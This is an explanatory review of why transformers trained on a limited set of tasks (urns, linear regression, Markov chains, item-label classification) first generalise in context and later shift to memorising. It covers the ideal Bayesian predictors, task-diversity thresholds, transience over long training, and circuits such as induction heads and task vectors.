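# Why transformers generalise during in-context learning, and why that generalisation is transient

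## In-context learning, memorising and generalising

In-context learning is when a neural network uses examples or other data in its input to adapt its predictions, with no change to the network itself. Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, do this routinely. Nobody builds the ability in, but it appears when a network trains on enough varied data. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, puts the highest probability on "Polish". The prompt doesn't name nationality as the topic, so the model infers it from the two examples and uses the fact about Curie it learned in training.

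These studies nearly always use a transformer, a network that takes in a sequence of items (words, numbers, colours of balls) and predicts the next one, usually by giving each possible item a probability. Its characteristic operation, attention, compares items in the sequence with one another and fetches information from the ones that match. The network's weights, a large collection of adjustable numbers, determine exactly what it computes. Training sets these weights by running a batch of sequences through the network, scoring the predictions, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeating this many thousands of times.

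The score is the training loss, an average of how wrong the predictions were. When predictions are probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the item that came next. If the network gave red a probability of 0.72 and blue 0.28, the loss is about 0.33 when the next ball is red and 1.27 when it is blue. When predictions are numbers, the loss is usually the squared error. The weights stay fixed after training, so anything the network learns from a new input must come from the computation it runs on that input.

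Xie and colleagues offered an early theory of how such an ability could arise. In their theory, every training document has a hidden "concept" behind it, such as the pattern of a short biography, where a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, the network has to infer the concept from the words so far. The best possible prediction is the average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable that concept is given the text. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution, and weighing hypotheses this way is Bayesian inference. Each further example in a prompt reduces the weight of the concepts that fit it worse, until one dominates. Xie and colleagues proved that if the right concept differs enough from the others, the predictions become optimal with enough examples, even though a prompt that jumps from Einstein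 to Gandhi looks little like a biography.

The proof assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family that generated the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, concludes that in-context learning of this kind is efficient on familiar tasks and depends on the assumptions encoded in the training mixture. This leaves open what happens when the task in the prompt was never in the training data. The question is hard even to pose properly for a language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Researchers therefore moved to small artificial settings where they choose the training tasks themselves.

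### The experimental design

The experimenters start from a wide distribution over tasks, where a task is one rule that generates sequences. They draw a fixed set of D tasks from it, and D is the task diversity of the training set. For each training sequence, they pick one of the D tasks at random and generate data from it, and they train the transformer to predict what comes next. Then they test it on new sequences from the same D tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the wide distribution. If it does well on the new tasks, it has learned something that applies beyond the tasks it was trained on.

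The D tasks repeat during training, but each sequence is new. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained their main model for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total, each with new inputs and new noise. "Memorising" here therefore means storing the D rules, not the sequences. A network that has stored the rules will predict well on new sequences, provided that one of those rules produced them.

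Four versions of the design recur in the literature, and the simplest uses urns. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, where each task is an urn with a fixed mix of coloured balls. A sequence is a series of balls drawn from one urn, each replaced before the next draw, so only the counts carry information. The wide distribution treats every possible mix of colours as equally likely (a uniform Dirichlet distribution). The urns held 8 to 16 colours, the sequences ran from 128 to 320 balls, and D ranged from 4 to 4,096. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) uses a similar design, with topics in place of urns and documents in place of sequences.

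The regression version comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), which found that a transformer could fit linear functions it had not seen in training about as well as standard least squares. Each task is a hidden list of coefficients, w. The sequence alternates between inputs x and outputs y, where y is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus random noise. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Raventós and colleagues turned this into a test of memorising by limiting training to a finite set of coefficient vectors. They mostly used 8 coefficients per task and up to 16 examples per sequence.

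A Markov chain is a process that moves between states, with probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current one. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used chains with ten states, so one task is a ten-by-ten table of transition probabilities. If all ten rows were identical, the chain would reduce to an urn.

In item-label classification, the sequence lists items with their labels and ends with an item whose label the network must fill in. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) introduced the contrast between in-context and in-weights learning in this setting. In the version of Wurgaft and colleagues, an item is a random vector with the label 0 or 1, each appearance has fresh noise, and the final item is always another noisy copy of one that appeared earlier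 in the sequence. Each item-label pair counts as one task here, so a single sequence mixes many tasks, whereas a sequence in the other settings comes from only one.

These toy worlds have a big advantage over language, which is that the ideal behaviour is computable. In fact there are two ideals.

### The two ideal predictors

The memorising predictor, M, is the best possible predictor if every sequence comes from one of the D training tasks. It starts with equal weight on all D tasks, reweights them by how well each explains the context, and averages their predictions:

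M(next | context) = Σᵢ P(task i | context) × P(next | task i, context), summed over the D training tasks.

The generalising predictor, G, is the best possible predictor if the task may be any draw from the wide distribution. The recipe is the same, except that the average runs over every task the distribution could produce, so an integral replaces the sum:

G(next | context) = ∫ P(task w | context) × P(next | task w, context) dw.

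M and G are both Bayesian and differ only in their priors, the weights placed on tasks before any data come in. M's prior puts all its weight on D separate tasks, while G's spreads it smoothly. Much of this literature discusses the same pair under other names, such as Park and colleagues' "retrieval" and "inference".

For urns, M reduces to a weighted average of the stored colour mixes. An urn's weight is proportional to the probability that it would have produced the balls seen so far. G has an even simpler form:

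G(colour) = (count of that colour + 1) / (balls seen + number of colours).

The extra 1 comes from the prior and has the same effect as drawing one ball of each colour before the sequence began. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) gives the matching formula for Markov chains, in which counts of transitions out of the current state replace counts of balls.

Take the smallest possible case, with two colours and two training urns. Urn A gives red with probability 0.8, urn B with probability 0.3. Three red balls and one blue come out. Urn A would produce that particular sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.1024, and urn B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.0189. The weights are therefore about 0.84 and 0.16, and M gives red 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.3, which is 0.72. G gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), which is 0.67. (The appendix of Wurgaft and colleagues prints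 a looser form of G, with only the length of the sequence in the denominator. Taken literally that would give red 4/4 and blue 2/4, which add up to more than 1, so it is presumably shorthand.)

After four balls the two predictors are hard to tell apart. But if a new urn, one that was not in training, yields 50 red balls in 100, G gives (50 + 1) / (100 + 2), exactly 0.5, while M gives about 0.3. M has only two hypotheses, and an even split is about 800,000 times more probable under urn B than under urn A, so nearly all the weight goes to B. M's prediction gets worse with more data. After 5 red in 10, it still splits its weight between the urns and gives 0.40, which is closer to the truth than its answer after a hundred balls. Park and colleagues note the same pattern for chains, where retrieval does worse on unseen chains as the context gets longer.

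M does better than G on the training urns. Suppose 10 balls drawn from urn A include 8 red. M already gives 0.80, the true value, while G gives 0.75. After a hundred balls with 80 red, G reaches 0.79, so it needs more balls to get close to the true value on familiar urns. More generally, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) report in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that picking a known chain out of a list takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one from scratch, but the network has to store the whole list in its weights, which in their setting means a ten-by-ten table for every chain.

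In regression the two predictors have their own names. M becomes the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. For each stored vector wᵢ, add up its squared errors on the examples so far and call the total Sᵢ. The estimate is then

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. G becomes ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a line while pulling the coefficients towards zero:

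ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X holds the inputs seen so far, one per row, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not use the training tasks. With a single coefficient, a noise variance of 0.25 and one example, x = 1 and y = 1, ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If the only training coefficients were 0.5 and −1, dMMSE would give 0.50, because it considers only these two values and 0.5 fits the example far better. More examples cannot move dMMSE's estimate outside the range of its stored vectors.

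Researchers can compare a transformer's outputs with these two fixed predictors at any point in training. Wurgaft and colleagues summarise the comparison as a score, relative distance, which runs from 0 at G to 1 at M. They later build a Bayesian theory of training on the same two predictors.

### When memorising means ignoring the context

For urns, regression and Markov chains, memorising still depends on the context, although the word suggests a network that answers from its weights and ignores its input. M has to use the context because it is the only clue to which of the D stored tasks produced the sequence. In the urn example, M moved from 0.55 before the first ball (the plain average of the two urns) to 0.72 after the fourth. The weights supply the list of candidate tasks, and the context selects from it, much as GPT-3 needs the prompt to select nationality and its weights to supply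 "Polish".

In classification, by contrast, each item has its own label, which stays the same across training sequences, and the final item is visible. M compares the final item with the D stored items, gives most weight to the nearest, and outputs the stored label, without using the labelled examples earlier in the sequence. This is in-weights learning, which means answering from associations stored during training rather than from the examples in the input. It is the special case of M in which the item itself identifies the task. G instead compares the final item with the items in the context and copies the label of the one that resembles it, which works equally well for items that were not in any training sequence.

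In classification, the final item always has a partner somewhere in the sequence, so even a perfect memoriser could use the context to narrow the list of candidates when noise makes two stored items hard to distinguish. The formula for M that Wurgaft and colleagues use leaves out this information. This small idealisation means that M is not quite the best possible predictor in classification, although it is for urns and regression.

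Classification also lets experimenters separate memorisation from in-context learning especially cleanly. They can remove every copy of the final item from the context, so that only labels stored during training can help the model, or they can use items that were not in the training data, so that only the context can help.

Papers define "in-context learning" differently because they study different settings. Raventós and colleagues reserve the term for solving new tasks, so a network matching dMMSE does not have it. Wurgaft and colleagues count any use of the context to improve predictions, so a network matching M on urns is also learning in context. The broader definition is easier to work with because it separates whether the network uses its context from whether what it does with that context would work on a task it has never seen.

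### The puzzle

Training reduces the loss on only the D training tasks, where M is optimal by construction. Raventós and colleagues make the same point about their own setup, where a transformer that fully minimises its training loss will behave like dMMSE. The objective doesn't reward success on new tasks. With an enormous number of tasks this would hardly matter, because the urns would densely cover the possible mixes and M's sum would turn into G's integral. At moderate D, M and G differ, yet transformers often behave like G. Wurgaft and colleagues break this puzzle into three questions.

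1. Why does a transformer learn G at all, when M has the lower training loss?
2. If something keeps it from reaching M, why does it land on G, out of all the imperfect solutions available?
3. Why does it learn G and then lose it?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call generalisation in this setting "rather paradoxical" and point out that the paradox also applies to diffusion models. An image diffusion model that fully optimised its training objective could only reproduce its training images. They argue that in both cases, any generalisation must come from the learner's failure to reach the optimum.

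A lack of room to store D tasks may well explain why the network falls short of M when D is very large, but it doesn't explain why the network learns G rather than some other imperfect solution. The network could store a few hundred of the tasks and ignore the rest, or output the average of all training tasks whatever the context contained. On Markov chains, it could count how often each state occurs and disregard the order of the states, which Gibson and colleagues find transformers do soon after training begins. G is also wrong about the training set, but it is right about the process that produced that set, which the network observes only through the D samples.

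The guess fails for the networks in the last of the three questions. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on classification data where copying a label from the context and recalling it from the weights would both give the right answer. The networks first learned to copy, but with further training copying faded and recall took over, while the training loss kept falling. Networks that show this transience evidently had room for the stored labels all along. Singh and colleagues also saw a practical risk, because developers who want compact models that are cheap to run often train them for much longer than they otherwise would. If transience carries over to such models, the extra training could remove their ability to learn from context.

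## What happens as training continues and as tasks are added

Researchers learned early that the training data affect whether a transformer uses its context. They learned about the effect of training time later, partly because the first experiments were too short to show it.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight labelled drawings and a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could copy a label from the context or recall it from its weights.

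They mainly varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to turn up in clusters. Words are bursty in this sense. A surname, for example, may be absent from most of a newspaper and then occur ten times in one article. In a bursty sequence, the final character also appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character appeared three times too, so the network couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the characters were random, and the final one seldom matched any of the examples.

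As the share of bursty sequences in the training data rose, the networks became better at learning new characters from context and worse at recalling labels. Adding characters had the same effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters went from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, a number reached by rotating and flipping the images. The lower frequency of each character doesn't fully explain the loss of recall, because the network with 1,600 characters was much slower to learn the labels even after the same number of exposures to each character. More variation among the drawings of a character also made networks rely more on context, which surprised the experimenters because it makes classification harder. The variation evidently hurt recall more than copying labels from the context.

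In all of these experiments, each network was good at only one of the two methods. Chan and colleagues got one network to do both by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the n-th most common item is proportional to 1/nᵃ. When a was 0, all characters were equally common and the network learned only from context. When a was 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies in many languages, the network recalled the labels of the ten most common characters and could still read the labels of new characters from the sequence. It never learned the labels of rare characters, whatever the skew. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, didn't learn from context on the same data.

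### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues used linear regression, which, unlike character labels, gives a precise standard for how far a network has generalised. In this setting, G is ridge regression and M is dMMSE. The noise variance was 0.25, and their main network had 8 layers. They trained separate networks on different numbers of tasks, up to about a million.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched dMMSE, so it did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. It then made much smaller errors than dMMSE on new tasks, but had a higher loss on the training tasks, where dMMSE achieves the minimum.

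Raventós and colleagues then kept the tasks fixed and increased the number of sequences from each. They raised the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and 1,024, and separately doubled the number of steps from 500,000 to a million. In both cases, the extra data moved the network away from ridge regression below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and closer to it above that threshold. The result above the threshold is surprising, because more evidence about the same tasks should make a network more like dMMSE at any D. At 32,768 tasks, the standard run already supplies about 3,900 sequences per task, and quadrupling that number still moved the network closer to ridge regression.

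This is a stronger claim than saying that memorising many tasks takes a long time. If it's right, a network above the threshold would never converge to dMMSE, and with unlimited data the switch from M to G would happen abruptly at a single value of D.

The networks above the threshold may simply not have trained for long enough. To check, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller, 4-layer network, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for up to 2 million steps. Well below the threshold, its distance from ridge regression fell to a minimum and then rose, which is transience in the regression setting. The number of steps needed to reach the minimum grew roughly as D to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. Above 1,024 tasks this pattern no longer held, and the distance was still falling when training ended.

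Raventós and colleagues also moved in a straight line from the weights of a network trained on many tasks to the weights of one that got a new task in every sequence. The loss didn't rise along the way, but it rose a lot when the first network had been trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks. This suggests that many-task networks end up in the same region of solutions as a network that has nothing to memorise.

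All of this evidence comes from finite runs, as the researchers acknowledge. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, also shrank towards the end of each run, and that could hide a late return to dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues later disputed the claim after seeing networks at high D move slowly towards M.

Two further results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the network generalises by accident. First, at moderate D the transformer did better on new tasks than a model that stores every training task only roughly, so that its memory blurs into something like G. Raventós and colleagues built this model by spreading each stored coefficient vector into a cloud, and they chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. Second, the threshold only about doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from roughly 2¹⁴ at 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ at 32.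 If the network generalised because the training tasks covered the whole range of possible tasks, the threshold should have grown exponentially.

The effect of task diversity also appears outside regression. Wurgaft and colleagues trace it to a 2022 study by Kirsch and colleagues on classifying scrambled images of digits, and list later demonstrations in modular arithmetic and another classification setting.

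### Transience

Chan and colleagues had noted in passing that some of their networks initially tended to rely on the context but lost this tendency as training went on. This is fairly unsurprising, because it happened when part of the training data was non-bursty. A network can't copy an answer that isn't in the sequence, so training on non-bursty sequences favours recall.

Singh and colleagues ruled out this explanation by making every training sequence bursty, so that copying could solve the whole training task. They used a 12-layer network and 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each, a combination that Chan and colleagues had found strongly favoured in-context learning. The earlier runs had stopped at 500,000 steps and showed no decline in this setting, but Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps.

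Copying and recall give the same answers on the training data, so Singh and colleagues tested them separately.

- The in-context test shows four drawings each of two characters and randomly assigns them the labels 0 and 1, which changes from sequence to sequence. Stored labels are no help here. Only the scores for 0 and 1 count, so guessing gives 50%.
- The in-weights test keeps the training labels but leaves the final character out of the examples. Guessing gives 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06%.

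In-context accuracy rose above 50%, peaked after step 500,000 and then declined until the ability disappeared. In-weights accuracy increased slowly and steadily. Meanwhile, accuracy on the training sequences was 100% and the training loss kept falling. The loss can fall even when every answer is right because it depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from about 0.105 to 0.010. A developer who tracked only the loss would therefore see steady improvement and miss the decline in in-context accuracy.

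The slow rise in in-weights accuracy probably understates how much the network recalls. In training, the right label always appears somewhere in the sequence, but in this test it never does, so the input is unfamiliar to the network. When Singh and colleagues tried a variant in which the right label appears next to the wrong character, accuracy started to grow sooner. The networks apparently combined stored labels with a tendency to pick a label present in the sequence.

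A stricter test swaps the familiar labels of two characters, so the labels in the context contradict those stored in the weights. In shorter runs on preprocessed images, networks trained on 1,600 characters never followed the context more than half the time. Networks trained on 12,800 characters did so for a while, then went back to the stored labels.

The decline was robust. Depth had no consistent effect on it, and the 18-layer network reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one. More characters raised the peak and slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with word vectors from LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, using clusters of similar vectors as the classes. In-context learning didn't emerge from every random starting point, but whenever it did, it later faded.

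Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained networks on Omniglot with fixed labels and only bursty sequences. Averaged over four random starting points, in-context accuracy rose early, then gradually declined as in-weights accuracy improved. Networks that reuse layers, the paper's main focus, kept more of their in-context ability than a standard network of the same depth.

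Singh and colleagues prevented this decline, at least for the length of their runs, by penalising large weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning also persists when the final image exactly matches one in the context. In the original experiment, the network usually had to match two different drawings of the same character.

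### Four behaviours on Markov chains

Park and colleagues found both the diversity effect and transience in a single experiment. They trained a 2-layer transformer on sequences of 512 states from between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains. They also found that networks differed both in whether they relied on stored chains and in what information they used from the context, so a competition between M and G was too simple a description.

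A network can count how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another. Park and colleagues call these unigram and bigram statistics. The network can use either kind of count to pick out stored chains or to estimate a new one, so there are four possible behaviours.

For example, two stored chains might each have two states, A and B. The first switches state with probability 0.9 at each step, and the second switches with probability 0.1. Both spend half their time in each state, so only pairs of consecutive states distinguish them. Suppose the context is A B A B A B.

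| Behaviour | How it predicts the next state | Probability of A next |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising from single states | Weights the stored chains by how well their long-run state frequencies fit the context, then averages their predictions | 0.50 |
| Memorising from pairs (M) | Weights the stored chains by how well they explain each transition, then averages their predictions | 0.90 |
| Generalising from single states | Uses the share of each state in the context and ignores the current state | 0.50 |
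| Generalising from pairs (G) | Counts the transitions out of the current state and adds 1 for each possible next state | 0.75 |

Park and colleagues told the behaviours apart with two tests. In the first, they shuffled the states in the context, which destroys the pairs but preserves how often each state appears. If the predictions changed a lot, the network was using pairs. In the second, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain, worked out the transition table that its predictions implied, and compared this table with the training chains and with an equally large set of random chains. If the network relies on stored chains, the table is closer to the training set. Otherwise, it is about equally far from both sets.

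After 839 steps of training, error on new chains dropped abruptly when the number of training chains reached about 64. With more training chains than that, error was almost the same on new chains as on training chains. With 128 training chains, error on both fell at around step 600. Error on new chains then began to rise, while error on training chains did not.

To explain this, Park and colleagues approximated each network's predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of the four behaviours. With 64 chains, the weight moved from generalising from single states to generalising from pairs, and after about 1,000 steps it began to shift slowly to memorising from pairs. Although they fitted the weights only on training chains, the same weights predicted the rise in error on new chains. The network was therefore probably switching to a method that suits the training chains better, rather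 than just getting worse in general.

The order of the stages can vary. At intermediate D, some networks memorised first, then generalised, then went back to memorising. With 128 chains and a different positional encoding, memorising from single states appeared first, and both pair-based methods appeared much later.

The threshold of 64 chains also depends on the network's width and the number of states. When Park and colleagues made the network four times wider, it needed 1,024 chains before it generalised from pairs. When they reduced the number of states to two, it almost never generalised from pairs, even with 2,048 chains. Two probabilities fully describe a two-state chain, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, so there is far less to store.

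### Mapping behaviour over training time and task diversity

Wurgaft and colleagues asked whether the same pattern appears across urns, regression and classification. To compare such different settings they needed a common scale, which is what relative distance provides. Write h for the trained network's predictions and d for a measure of the distance between two sets of predictions. Then

r = [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M)

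relative distance = (r + 1) / 2.

For probabilities, d is the symmetrised KL divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two predicted probabilities in both directions. For regression, d is Euclidean distance.

In the one-coefficient regression example, where the context was x = 1 and y = 1, ridge regression (G) estimated 0.80 and dMMSE (M) estimated 0.50. Suppose a network predicts 0.74 for another x = 1. Its prediction is 0.06 from G and 0.24 from M, and G and M are 0.30 apart. So r = (0.06 − 0.24) / 0.30 = −0.6, and the relative distance is 0.2, which means the prediction is a fifth of the way from G to M.

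Relative distance shows which predictor the network is nearer to, but little about how near it is. If the network had predicted 2.0, it would be 1.2 from G and 1.5 from M, and its relative distance would be 0, the same as for a perfect match with G. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore report the absolute distances too. At the very start of training the network resembles neither predictor, but this phase passes quickly. Relative distance also becomes less informative when D is so large that M and G nearly coincide, because it then divides one small number by another.

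For each map they trained eleven networks for 100,000 steps, doubling D from one network to the next, from 4 up to 4,096. The map plots training time against D, and the colour at each point shows the relative distance. They repeated this for different context lengths, network widths and task sizes, producing 72 maps in all.

In all three settings the map splits into two regions, one close to M and one close to G, with a fairly narrow boundary between them. Networks trained on more tasks reach this boundary later. At a fixed training time, increasing D shifts the outcome from memorising to generalising, and the value of D at which this happens is the diversity threshold for that training time. At a fixed, intermediate D, a network generalises first and memorises with further training, which is transience. The training step at which relative distance reaches 0.5 is the crossover time, N*. Wurgaft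 and colleagues illustrate transience with 256 urns, 64 regression tasks and 512 item-label pairs, so the intermediate range differs between settings.

### Why few, intermediate and many tasks give different results

When tasks are added, the network sees fewer sequences from each one. The urn networks trained on 64 sequences per step, so after 1,000 steps a network with 4 urns has seen about 16,000 sequences from each, and a network with 4,096 urns has seen about 16. The second network also has about a thousand times as many colour mixes to store. It gains less by storing them, because M's advantage over G on the training tasks shrinks as those tasks cover more of the possible colour mixes.

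With few tasks, all of these factors favour M. The network has plenty of data on each task and little to store, and M predicts the training sequences much better than G. By the time the network predicts well, it already behaves like M, so no generalising phase appears.

At intermediate D, the network takes longer to store the tasks than to learn G, which doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so it comes to resemble G first. With further training it moves to M, because M has a lower training loss.

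With many tasks, the run ends before the crossover, so the network appears to generalise permanently. Wurgaft and colleagues trained some urn networks for longer, with a gradually falling learning rate, and observed the crossover at higher diversity. They extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512.

A network that still generalises at the last step may be on its way to memorising, or it may have settled on G permanently, as Raventós and colleagues believe happens above their threshold. A map that stops at 100,000 steps can't distinguish these cases. Which one applies depends on what causes the crossover.

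## The circuits behind each behaviour

Comparing a network's outputs with G and M shows what it predicts but not how it computes this. To find out how, researchers search small transformers for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position in the sequence. At first this vector records only the item at that position. Each layer then adds to it in two steps. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, then a feed-forward block transforms each position's vector separately. Some experiments leave out the feed-forward blocks to keep the network simple. Because each step adds to the vector instead of replacing it, later layers can read both the original item and what earlier layers added.

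### How an induction head works

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, uses the sequence A B C A B to explain the best-known circuit. C followed B earlier, so C is a sensible prediction for what comes next. A transformer can make this prediction in two steps, one per layer.

In the first layer, a previous-token head copies every item to the position after it. Each position then holds its own item and its predecessor:

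| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A | B | C | A | B |
| Predecessor, written by the first layer | none | A | B | C | A |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 5, where the current item is B, attends to positions whose predecessor is B. The only one is position 3, so the head copies the item there, C, and the network predicts C.

The first step is necessary because position 3 initially contains no information about the B before it. A head that looked for B among the original items would find position 2 and copy B itself. The circuit therefore needs two layers. The review also lists evidence that the circuit matters. In small transformers without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads damages in-context learning, and the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. Induction heads also form abruptly during training, at the same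 time as in-context learning sharply improves.

On a Markov chain, the same state can have several different successors, so instead of copying one of them, the head spreads its attention over all the matching positions and averages what it finds there. Suppose a chain with three states has produced A B A C A B A. The positions that follow an A hold B, C and B, so the average is two thirds B and one third C. G would give B a probability of 1/2, because it adds 1 to each count, but the two predictions converge as the context gets longer. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* introduced this version of the circuit. Its networks first made uniform predictions, then counted single states, and then switched rapidly to counting pairs. The paper also gave evidence that the single-state solution delays the pair-based one.

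The switch is rapid because the circuit has several parts that are of little use separately. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held some of a network's internal activity fixed during training and identified three sub-circuits that interact to produce an induction head. Gibson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simplified transformer. Its two most important parameters set how heavily the first layer weights the previous state and how heavily the second layer weights matching positions. While both are near zero, raising either one barely reduces the loss, so learning stalls.

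Two weak regularities in the data still push both numbers upwards. For example, a randomly drawn chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so the previous state is a little informative even without the second half of the circuit. When the researchers removed this regularity, the first layer's preference for the previous state grew more slowly, as their theory predicted. Once both numbers are large enough, the loss drops steeply.

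### Tracing circuits on Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues then asked which circuit produces each of the four behaviours that Park and colleagues described. They used chains with ten states and a two-layer transformer, in which each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward block.

They drew the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the vectors passed between them. After splitting attention into its parts, they had 23 edges. They ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded every vector. Then they ran it again on the same sequences with one edge ablated, meaning they replaced its vector with the average over all 512 sequences. The edge then carried no information about the particular sequence. If the predictions hardly changed, the network wasn't relying on that edge.

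They did this for each edge in turn and kept only the ones with a large effect. An edge that seems unimportant while everything else is intact may matter once other edges are gone, so they also cut all the discarded edges at once and checked whether adding or removing any single edge made a difference. This left a handful of edges for each behaviour.

The circuits for single-state statistics are the simplest. In the generalising circuit, the first attention step averages all the states in the sequence to get their frequencies, and the first feed-forward block turns these into a prediction. The memorising circuit computes the same average, but both feed-forward blocks combine it with the current state to retrieve stored transition probabilities.

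Only the circuits corresponding to G and M use pairs. The researchers found an induction head for G and a circuit they call a task recognition head for M.

| Component | Induction head (G) | Task recognition head (M) |
|---|---|---|
| First attention step | Writes each state's predecessor beside it | Writes each state's predecessor beside it |
| First feed-forward block | Re-encodes each pair, although an induction head could work without this | Converts each pair into a code |
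| Second attention step | Selects positions whose predecessor matches the current state | Averages the codes over the whole sequence |
| Second feed-forward block | Turns the averaged successors into a prediction | Uses the average and the current state to output stored transition probabilities |

The averaged code is known as a task vector, because it summarises which chain produced the sequence. In symbols, if λ is the code for a pair of neighbouring states and n is the length of the sequence, then

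task vector φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ),

where sₙ is the current state and ψ stands for the second feed-forward block. The task recognition head therefore gets the transition probabilities from the weights, whereas the induction head gets them from the context.

The code for a pair has to capture the combination of its two states, not just add a code for the first to a code for the second. For example, in both A B A B A B and A A A B B B, the five neighbouring pairs have A as their first state three times and B twice, and A as their second state twice and B three times. If the codes were sums, the two sequences would have the same average code, even though one switches at every step and the other only once. A code that equals 1 when the two states differ and 0 when they match would average 1.0 for the first sequence and 0.2 for the second. The memorising circuit therefore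 needs the first feed-forward block, which is the component that can compute such combinations.

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by patching, which means copying part of the network's internal activity from one input to another. They ran the network on a sequence from chain B, saved the task vector, and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A. The network then made predictions using B's transition probabilities. Patching also worked in the circuit that memorises from single states, so the network seems to use task vectors for memorising in general.

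They also measured how much information the task vector carries about which chain produced the sequence. During training, this information rose towards its maximum, which is log₂ 64, or 6 bits, for 64 equally likely chains. Task vectors from different chains were spread out and overlapped early in training, but later formed separate clusters. Results from simple linear decoders trained to read the vectors suggest that a task vector encodes how probable each stored chain is, rather than the transition frequencies in the sequence. This encoding closely matches the formula for M.

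However, the clean memorising circuit comes from a network trained on 32 chains, too few for an induction head to form. With 64 or 128 chains, the same small set of edges no longer reproduced the predictions well, and the researchers had to add many more edges to recover the performance. Park and colleagues had seen transience with 128 chains, so the small circuit works less well in a setting where memorising follows a generalising phase. Patching still worked at both sizes, which suggests that these networks rely on task vectors but have extra connections missing from the diagram.

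A task vector can support generalising as well as memorising. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal network that can only encode pairs, average them and decode the result, so it can't form an induction head. When they trained it on very many chains and let the task vector hold about 100 numbers, as many as a transition table has entries, it predicted new chains about as well as G. When they trained it on few chains, it memorised them, even if the task vector could hold the whole table. They then forced the second attention step of a full transformer to average uniformly, which rules out an induction head, and all four behaviours still appeared when the network's vectors were large enough. A network whose output matches G therefore doesn't necessarily have an induction head.

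### What replaces in-context learning in classification

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh and a partly different team later reproduced the transience seen in the 2023 study, using a much smaller network. The network has two layers with eight attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. Each sequence consists of two labelled drawings and a third to classify, which always shows the same character as one of the first two. There were 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and every character kept its label throughout training.

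In-context learning again appeared early and later vanished. But pure recall did not replace it, which the 2023 results had already hinted at. When the right label was missing from the sequence, the network's accuracy was only 0.08% (guessing would give 0.008%), even in a run 16 times as long as the main one. When the right label was present but possibly beside the wrong drawing, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. The network was using its stored knowledge to choose between the labels in the context.

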